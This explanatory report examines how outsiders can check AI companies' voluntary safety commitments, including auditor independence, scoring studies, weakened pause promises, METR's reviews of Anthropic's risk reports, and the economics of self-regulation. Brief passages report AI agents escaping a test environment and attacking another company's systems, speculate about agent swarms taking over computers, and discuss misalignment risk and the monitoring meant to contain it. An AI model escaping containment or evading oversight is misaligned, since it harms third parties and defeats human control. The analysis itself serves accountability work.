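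Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The table supports this objection, since each company picks its auditor and writes the standards for its controls. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) goes further and concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

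The signatories can reasonably argue that six competitors might never have agreed on a text that settled every detail. Zuckerberg told reporters after the signing that "this is a start", and the December dates give this some support because they added detail within about two months. The defence should be easier to judge by February 2027, when the companies will have either published useful details about their auditors and standards or failed to do so.

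### Who counts as an independent auditor

The sharpest dispute over the wording is about the outside auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a clean report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system.

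Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, the kind of service the accord creates demand for. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The article's summary openly includes a commercial benefit, which is that a credible market also protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't."

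Their diagnosis is still correct, as the text of the accord shows, but their interest matters more in judging the remedy. Desai wants assessors to disclose business ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Any competent assessor could do these things. She also favours accreditation "where appropriate", which is harder to judge. Accreditation could keep out incompetent firms, but also favour established audit firms over small research groups that know far more about frontier models.

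Desai accepts that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, and auditors, who know how to examine a company's controls and records. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which runs a certification for AI agents, are trying to combine the two. They pair a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Their product is for AI agents, however, and an audit under the accord would also have to cover what happens while a company trains a model.

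Assessors can also lack independence for reasons other than fees. METR, for example, depends on the companies for access even when it takes no income from them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. Since almost every qualified assessor has some tie to the companies, a commitment should disclose those ties instead of just calling the assessor "independent".

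### The auditor clause, rewritten

Under the September text, each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". Suppose that on 30 December a signatory hires a consultancy that advised it on those controls, asks for a short letter by 2029 and tells nobody. The signatory has met the December deadline. Whether it has broken the September promise depends on what "independent" means, and nobody is responsible for deciding that.

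A version that an outsider could check might read:

1. By 31 December 2026 the company will publish the name of its outside assessor, the fee, and any other business ties between them since 2024. The assessor must not have designed, supplied or advised on any control that it assesses.
2. By 31 January 2027 the company will publish what each control is meant to detect or prevent, and how often it may fail. Only the assessor will see details that would help an attacker.
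3. By 30 June 2027, and every six months after that, the assessor will test the controls and publish its findings. It will list any control that it did not test and any access that the company refused.
4. The company may remove dangerous details and trade secrets from the findings, but the assessor will state publicly whether the removals affect its conclusions.
5. If a control fails more often than the company said it may, the company will not release a more capable model until the assessor has confirmed the repair.
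6. If the company breaks any of these terms, its board committee will announce the breach within seven days and publish an explanation within 30.
7. The company may change these terms only after 60 days' public notice with reasons. No change applies to an assessment that has already begun.

The second term, "operating as intended," matters most, but it means little until the company writes down what it intended. A filter designed to stop half of all dangerous requests is operating as intended if it stops half. The minimum standards due in January could fill this gap, but the companies have not promised to publish them.

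With these terms, a journalist could check on 1 January whether each company had named its assessor, on 1 February whether it had described its controls, and on 1 July whether the findings had been published. The journalist still could not tell whether the assessor had done the work well. Desai's independent quality review would help with that.

The rewrite has drawbacks. A company that must publish an acceptable failure rate has a reason to choose a high one, though readers could see it and compare it with a competitor's. Some companies might also refuse to sign. Negotiators could then give up the fifth term's halt on releases before they gave up publication. Outsiders who can see a failure can still object to a release, but they can't check whether a company has obeyed a halt that depends on secret findings.

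### A withheld framework and ten broad principles

Two other promises from 2026 are hard to check. The public has not seen the first, though it may be precise. The second has been made public, but it is very general.

The withheld text belongs to a voluntary framework under Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which gives the government early access to frontier models so it can review them before wider release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that leading companies met officials at the White House in early August to settle the framework. It was still unpublished on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release it. The groups ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that security might justify withholding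 some passages, but not the standards or the basic structure. They also argued that sharing the text only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller developers.

Londoño, who later partly welcomed the accord, was much harsher about this framework. In *Cato’s Londoño*, an August 2026 news release from the Cato Institute, he objects that the public does not know what the tests cover or what they found. He also asks whether a company could still be liable for a false safety claim after the government had approved its model.

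The framework may be strong even though it is secret. Officials who can test a model directly may verify far more than someone reading company reports can, and the private text may contain exact deadlines. But the public has to trust both the companies and the officials, and cannot tell whether either have done what they agreed to do.

The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are public. They grew out of a meeting King Charles III held at Dumfries House in Scotland about two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The ten principles cover matters such as human control, fairness, dignity and environmental protection. Under one, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design".

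LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They may still be useful as a statement of shared aims, for instance to an employee who wants to argue against a release. But to check the promise of honesty, an outsider would need to know which test a model has to pass, what score it needs and who runs the test.

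## Checking whether companies keep their commitments

Few real promises are as easy to check as the rewritten auditor clause. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept its promises by scoring the evidence it publishes, comparing successive versions of its policy, or getting permission to look inside the company.

### Scoring the White House promises

In the most thorough example of scoring, Wang and colleagues studied the eight promises that 16 companies made to the White House. They split the promises into 30 indicators, two to seven for each promise, using the promises' own wording. They gathered what each company had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, research papers, security policies and the rules of bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. They used an AI search engine to find more documents, which they checked by hand. They ignored leaks,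 news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company one or zero on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They gave the same score in 363 cases (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. That rate is about midway between perfect agreement and the agreement expected by chance, since two people scoring at random, in roughly the proportions of the final scores, would agree about half the time. The paper nevertheless calls it substantial agreement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to vague promises, such as "protecting children". They published a reason and a source for every final score, so a company can challenge any of them.

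OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4 (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score is 53% in one version of the paper and 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings, a difference that hardly matters. The company totals in the text add up to 252 of 480 points (52.5%), and the individual scores in the grid add up to 256 (53.3%).

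| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting what models can and cannot do | 7 | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| AI for problems such as climate change | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Guarding model weights | 3 | 17% |

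The 92% is misleading because the researchers gave full marks to the many companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the table.

Scores on individual indicators show more clearly what companies were willing to publish. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

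The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The scores fit three explanations. The Forum may spread good practice, or careful companies may be more likely to join it. Its members are also mostly very large, and may score higher because large companies publish more documents that can earn them points.

### Where the 17% comes from

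People are most likely to quote the figure for model weights, but it rests on only 48 possible points, from three indicators for each of 16 companies.

- Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI described how they protect their weights from attack (4 points).
- Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff (1 point).
- Google, Microsoft and OpenAI described limits on which staff can reach the weights (3 points).

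That makes 8 points out of 48, or 16.7%. Five companies share the points, and the other 11 have none.

The body of the paper gives a different average, 22.9%, or 11 points out of 48. The extra three points belong to Palantir, which has full marks in the paper's charts but is listed in the introduction as scoring zero. If the charts are right, ten companies scored zero. With so few indicators, a single company can move the average by six percentage points, so anyone citing the average should say which version they are using.

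### What a zero means, and what a one means

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence good enough to earn the point. The company may have broken its promise, kept it without saying so, or described the measure in a document that the search missed. Companies have a good reason to say little about how they secure model weights, since a detailed account could help a thief. But at least one company disclosed something under each of the three indicators, so some disclosure was safe.

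Promises that did not fit a company's business distorted the scores. They raised scores for labelling, but may have lowered scores for protecting model weights among firms that largely did not develop models.

A score of one doesn't prove that a company kept its word, either. Wang and colleagues set a minimum standard and gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for instance, earned the point on protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter with some of the companies' own claims. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme as proof that it had kept its promise on outside reports, but received no credit because it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

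Public evidence is weakest when a safety measure exists but does not work everywhere. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that this was the most serious item in the company's report, although most of the press led with something else. Throughout those months, a researcher scoring Anthropic from its documents would have given it credit for filtering, and the public learned of the lapse from Anthropic itself.

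### Did the promises change anything?

Even perfect scores for adherence would not show that the promises had made companies safer, because a company can earn points for things it was already doing. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would red-team its models.

Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, after they had signed, and scored no companies that had refused to sign. Estimating the effect of a promise requires comparing scores before and after signing, and comparing companies that signed with companies that did not. Suppose Larkfield rises from 12 points to 20 after signing, while its competitor Moorgate, which did not sign, rises from 10 to 17 over the same period. Seven of Larkfield's eight points may reflect changes across the whole industry, which would leave about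 one point for the promise. Even that estimate could be too low, because Moorgate may have improved to keep up with Larkfield.

The companies' old web pages and model reports survive, so researchers could use them to score the same 30 indicators as of June 2023. This would be tedious but well worth doing. Companies could make later studies easier by keeping a public page that lists every commitment they have made next to what they have done about each, as Anthropic does, a practice Wang and colleagues praise.

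### How the promises to pause have changed

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. Researchers can catch this by saving each version of a policy and comparing them clause by clause. The company's own list of changes is best read last, because the company chose what to include. The comparison also has to cover new documents, since a duty can be strong in one document and missing from another. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have each added a second framework for legal purposes alongside their original one.

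The most important changes of 2025 and 2026 concern what a company will do if its safeguards fall behind its models, and whether that depends on what its competitors do.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording | The company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From 2023, an implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable | From February 2026, no general promise to pause; the July 2026 policy promises a delay only while the company has a significant lead with a model that can automate AI research | Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, and a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead |
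| OpenAI | From December 2023, release only if risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and further development only if it was "high" or lower | From April 2025, it may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them | The rival's model would already have raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it less |
| Google DeepMind | From May 2024, if safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause or take other steps, such as more precise testing | From February 2025, its use of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Some measures protect society only if all the relevant developers use them |

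Four conditions narrow OpenAI's clause. The company must first confirm that the rival has released such a model and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's clause has no comparable list of conditions, so it is harder to hold the company to it.

Meta reached a similar position through its definition of critical risk. Under its 2025 framework, it would stop developing a model whose critical risk it could not reduce, but a risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The duty to stop would therefore not apply if a competitor's model already offered the same help, even though the definition did not mention competitors.

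Companies' conduct does not always follow their written commitments. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026, more than a year after it had loosened its safety framework.

Anthropic's change has drawn the most argument, partly because the company had promised the most. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, made it one of nine criticisms of the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the list and the reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin also complained that Anthropic's second framework, written for legal compliance, has no binding rules for models the company uses only internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He answered the wider criticism by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at commercial cost, including strict filters for biology, support for California's AI law and, in Mowshowitz's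 summary, a delay to its Mythos model.

The list is more relevant to whether Anthropic cares about safety than to whether outsiders can rely on its promises, because Anthropic chose each of those costly actions when the time came. A promise to pause was valuable because it would apply even when the company would rather not pause.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has graded AI companies since 2024. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas covering 37 indicators. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

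| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F | F |

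The industry as a whole was weakest on "existential safety", which covers whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's.

The Index's main finding on commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, some by making the promise depend on competitors. The reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grades in the Future of Life Institute's table barely reflect this. Anthropic kept its C+ from the winter and got a B- for its framework, the highest mark in that column, even though the institute advised it to reverse its change on pausing. Because a grade averages many things, a company can offset a weaker promise with better transparency or more testing. For readers interested in one particular promise, its text is a better guide than the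 grade.

The panel has its own views on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven reviewers, said in the Index that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the texts justify, since OpenAI's clause, for example, rules out an adjustment that would meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

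Reviewers' leanings can distort grades most where there is most room for judgement, and these reviewers chose their own weights. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether all seven gave Meta a D or whether the grades ranged from B to F. The finding on pauses is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new documents, though a sceptic of catastrophic risk might welcome the same changes.

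Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of its models, told Axios that the Index penalises open models. It said its customers decide how to adjust and deploy the models and can add whatever controls they need. It also said it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection has some force against any score for filters and monitoring, because a company cannot impose these on copies that other people run. But it does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul in 2024, which an open developer can write as easily as a closed one. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so the institute graded them on public evidence alone.

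Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and cited the fact that more than half of them now take part. Their participation shows interest in the grades but not necessarily a change in safety practice.

### Telling a revision from a retreat

Safety frameworks have to change, because a company that kept its 2023 tests would now be using tests that every model passes. When a company changes a promise, outsiders have to judge whether it did so because it had learned something, because the promise had become inconvenient, or both.

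The easiest clue to check is the timing of changes to a commitment. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its third-level security standard had to stop, excluding the most sophisticated. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The narrower scope may well be more realistic, since stopping a skilled and trusted employee is extremely hard. But a company that relaxes a requirement about a week before it has to meet it should expect suspicion, and giving 60 days' notice of the change would have prevented most of that suspicion.

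A company's reason for weakening a commitment is usually easier to check if it concerns the safety measure rather than competitors. Anthropic's reason for testing less often was that its teams needed time to improve the tests, and an outsider can check later whether the tests improved. The claim that rivals will not stop is much harder to check, and a company can keep using it indefinitely.

When a company drops a promise, what replaces it also matters. When Anthropic gave up fixed tests in October 2024, it agreed to make a positive case instead, a fair exchange that arguably made the policy stricter. The February 2026 change was not a fair exchange. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a company that carried on would at least have had to admit that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only while it is in the lead, when it has the least to lose from a delay.

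By these standards, the February 2026 change was a retreat, whatever its motive, but it may still have been the right decision. If pausing alone would let a less careful company take the lead, keeping the promise could make the world more dangerous. It is also better for a company that knows it will not pause to admit this than to leave the promise in its policy. The four companies' reasons still weaken any argument that relies on them to stop voluntarily, because each now makes its restraint depend at least partly on what others do.

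Companies can make this kind of judgement easier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, opens with a list of changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. This is good practice, and it lets readers see that the verdicts from February and August may be based on different standards.

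### METR's review of October 2026

In the August report, Anthropic also argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that Anthropic did not intend. It rated this risk as low, up from very low in February. It reasoned that the models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm from any remaining misalignment.

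Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". They did not test the models or examine Anthropic's records. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers say they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change their conclusions.

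Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

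METR agreed that risk was low but doubted much of the evidence offered for that conclusion. Those doubts matter more for the future than for July 2026, because the protection that comes from models' limited abilities disappears as they improve. A headline such as "outside experts agree that risk is low" would be accurate but would omit the doubts, which are the most useful part of the review.

The finding about monitoring also shows the value of inside access. Jurkovic and colleagues compared the company's public account with its internal one and found the public account too flattering. Wang and colleagues could not have found this with their method, which takes what companies publish at face value.

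### What deeper access revealed, and what readers could not see

On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be accountable for decisions based on facts it cannot publish because they are commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture.

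METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in November, looks more closely at another part of the August report, on the danger that AI speeds up AI research too quickly for safety work to keep pace. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. This matters for judging whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments, as well as for assessing risk, because a company's duties under its framework depend on which thresholds its models have crossed.

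Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

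METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between 12 August and 29 October it studied test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff, though it did not ask to use the models themselves. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

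Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive for a safety-minded company, but a company protecting its profits would give the same reason. METR did at least win the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether they mattered, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

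Reports can be published without heavy redaction. According to METR's early 2026 study of AI agents inside four companies, the companies removed almost nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it marks. How much companies redact depends largely on the subject, since the speed of a company's research is a more valuable secret than how it monitors its agents.

### Can a guest be a check?

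Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, calls the comparison absurd. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

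METR has reached conclusions about Anthropic that an evaluator captured by the company would be unlikely to reach. In May 2026 it found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate, and in November it wrote that the company's models may already have crossed a threshold. Friendship may still soften evaluators' judgements without anyone, including the evaluators, noticing.

The objections about size and power are harder to answer. Thirty-five people cannot watch a company of thousands, so they have to choose a few questions and trust the company on the rest. The most METR can do is publish a criticism or leave. Leaving would hurt Anthropic's reputation, but outsiders would lose their only view into the company. More evaluators with different funders would help with the problem of size. Fixing the lack of power requires either a law or a contract that the company cannot easily cancel.

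### Using the methods together

Suppose Larkfield promises that attackers will get dangerous biology answers on at most 5% of their requests. A researcher reads its published summary, which reports 3%, and records the promise as kept. A colleague compares the last two versions of the policy and notices that "requests" has become "requests that Larkfield judges dangerous". The change appeared two weeks before the test. An evaluator with access to the raw results then finds that Larkfield's staff excluded 40 of the 55 answers attackers obtained, judging them harmless, and that the rate would have been 11% under the old wording.

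The researcher was right that the evidence existed. But the evaluator knew which records to ask for only because the wording had changed, and could see them only because Larkfield agreed. It therefore makes sense to start with the easy comparisons, because they produce precise questions, and a company that refuses to answer a precise question reveals more than one that refuses a general request for access.

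| Method | Access needed | Cost | Independence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring public evidence | Anything the company has published | Moderate: Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents and scored 480 pairs twice | High, because the company's consent is unnecessary | Treating silence as failure, or good paperwork as good conduct |
| Comparing versions over time | Old and new policy texts | Low: one careful reader can do it in days | High, if someone has saved the old versions | Missing conduct that changes while the text stays the same, or taking a sensible update for a retreat |
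| Outside review with inside access | Internal reports, data and staff | High: months of expert work, and the time of company staff | Limited, because the company controls access and often redactions | Relying on evidence that the company selected, and reaching conclusions that readers cannot check |

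## Deciding whether voluntary commitments can replace law

A researcher who discovers that Larkfield has reworded its promise can publicize the change, but cannot fine the company or stop the release. Supporters of voluntary commitments think such publicity, together with the companies' good sense, can achieve much of what a law would, while critics think this works only as long as the companies want it to.

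The two sides sometimes have different uses for commitments in mind. Commitments could replace law, with legislators leaving frontier AI to the companies. They could fill a gap until legislators act. Or they could supplement a law by adding precautions it does not require. The serious dispute is about replacing law, since hardly anyone objects to supplementing it, and most critics accept filling a gap if it really is temporary.

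### The case for relying on commitments

Companies know their own models better than anyone else. Moonshot noticed its model's hacking ability growing during training, and OpenAI found the gap in its own monitoring. A legislator would not have known to ask about either. Regulators can keep up with simpler systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that by early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, mostly narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess. None of them used generative AI, so the FDA's record is weak evidence that a regulator could judge a frontier model.

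AI companies' expertise is a good reason to involve them in drafting the rules, but not to let them judge whether they have complied. A drug company also knows its drug better than the regulator does, and it still has to hand over its trial data and wait for a decision.

Companies can also change a promise much faster than a legislature can change a statute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Anthropic's safety policy, by contrast, went through five versions between February and July 2026. Promises can also outlast a government. Wang and colleagues point out that the 2023 commitments to the White House survived after a later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

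But a company can loosen a promise as quickly as it can tighten one, and four leading companies have loosened their promises to pause. A legislature can get some of the same speed by putting the duty in a statute and letting a regulator update the test methods without a vote. Amodei himself does not want promises to replace law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and the pace of AI development.

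Supporters expect reputation to punish a company that breaks its word, and Amodei gives the most concrete account of how this might work. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because good researchers are scarce, but it is an employer's account of its own recruiting, and he doesn't name the practice, calling it only "X".

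The evidence on customers is better. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that held certificates under international management standards. The firms chose how closely to follow the standards based partly on their customers' preferences, how much those customers checked, and what sanctions the firms expected from them. So customers can enforce a promise if they care about it and can see whether the company keeps it. A business that pays for a chatbot will notice if it leaks data, but it probably won't notice whether the chatbot would help a stranger grow a pathogen, and may have no commercial reason to find out.

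The remaining argument against law is that it may come too early or cost small firms too much. A statute written in 2023 might have required tests that every current model passes, and paying lawyers and auditors is a greater burden for a firm of 50 people than for Google. Both worries are reasonable, but a legislature can exempt small developers, and rules that large companies shape can hurt small ones too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors.

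David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues against hurrying for a different reason, which is that existing security laws would already punish companies for neglect. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports his argument and safety advocates' reply that those laws apply only after the damage. Fear of a later penalty may be enough to make a company careful about ordinary harms, but it works less well for catastrophes because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If an accident costs $5 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, the company will pay at most a fifth of the bill, so it may take less care than the full cost would justify.

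### The case against

Critics of relying on voluntary commitments point out that much of the harm from a company's failures falls on others. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The economic damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

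Companies bear some of the harm when self-regulation fails. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers, not just the firm responsible. A bad enough accident at OpenAI would hurt Anthropic and Google too. This gives an industry a reason to police itself, and Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. But she also notes that a firm can enjoy many of the benefits of the association's work without joining.

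Firms that never sign are a problem for any voluntary scheme. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord of September 2026, and neither did any Chinese developer. Wang and colleagues add that even a well-meaning signatory may struggle, because voluntary measures are less likely to change whole markets and supply chains. If a safety measure also depends on chip suppliers or cloud providers, one company cannot carry it out alone.

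Critics of voluntary commitments sometimes overstate how much further law would reach. An American statute would bind Amazon, but it could not control how Moonshot trains a model in Beijing, and it would be hard to stop people from downloading the weights afterwards. Law reaches further than promises at home, but abroad both depend on agreement between governments, which is why Amodei's plan includes coordination with China.

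Finally, nobody outside the company can use a voluntary commitment to force a halt, whereas the FDA can recall a medical device or withdraw its authorisation. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to the FDA's rules, and says voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design, though in practice they govern the most capable systems. He made the ratings alone and accepts that another analyst might disagree on borderline cases, but there is little to dispute about the power to halt.

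An official with the power to halt a model may stop one that is safe and delay its benefits, or a government may use the power against a company it dislikes. Courts and appeals can limit such abuse, but they slow the decision.

### Why a careful company may drop a safeguard

The argument about competition is easier to judge with numbers. Larkfield and its rival Moorgate are each deciding whether to keep a costly safeguard, such as a filter that slows every answer. The table gives their yearly profits in hundreds of millions of dollars.

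| | Moorgate keeps it | Moorgate drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield keeps it** | Larkfield 6, Moorgate 6 | Larkfield 2, Moorgate 8 |
| **Larkfield drops it** | Larkfield 8, Moorgate 2 | Larkfield 4, Moorgate 4 |

If Moorgate keeps the filter, Larkfield earns 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping it. If Moorgate drops the filter, Larkfield earns 4 by dropping its own and 2 by keeping it. Larkfield therefore earns 2 more by dropping the filter, whatever Moorgate does. Moorgate faces the same choice, so both drop the filter and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

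A penalty can reverse the choice if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the company has to pay it, exceeds 2. Keeping the filter then pays better whatever the rival does. A fine of 5 is enough if an inspector catches half of all breaches, since the expected penalty is 2.5. If the inspector catches only 30%, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 and both firms drop the filter again. The fine would then have to rise to about 7.

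The two firms could write a penalty into a private agreement. For example, each firm could put down a deposit of 3, which it would lose if it dropped the filter. This works if both sign. If only Larkfield signs, it keeps the filter and earns 2 while Moorgate earns 8. Larkfield would have earned 4 by staying out, so it will not sign alone. A law that binds both firms solves this problem, and so would an agreement that takes effect only when both have signed.

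Suppose customers care about safety. If only one firm has the filter, customers worth 3 move to it from the other firm. The firm without the filter then earns 5 instead of 8, and the firm with it earns 5 instead of 2. Each firm now does better by keeping the filter, earning 6 rather than 5 if the other keeps it and 5 rather than 4 if the other drops it, so neither needs a regulator to make it do so. But this depends on customers being able to tell the firms apart. If only half of them notice the difference, business worth only 1.5 moves, and dropping the filter pays again.

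Firms that meet repeatedly can also discipline each other. Larkfield might keep its filter for as long as Moorgate does, and drop it for good once Moorgate drops its own. Moorgate then gains 2 in the year it cheats and loses 2 in every later year, because it earns 4 instead of 6. If *d* is the value today of a dollar earned next year, allowing for the chance that the rivalry ends first, Moorgate does best to keep the filter when

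2*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which means *d* ≥ 0.5.

Most businesses can easily meet that condition. It gets harder to meet if cheating stays hidden. For example, if Larkfield takes two years to notice, *d* has to be at least 0.71. The condition can fail if one year's lead might decide the contest, because the cheater then has little to fear from later years. Some people in AI companies expect such a race once models can do most of the work of building their successors.

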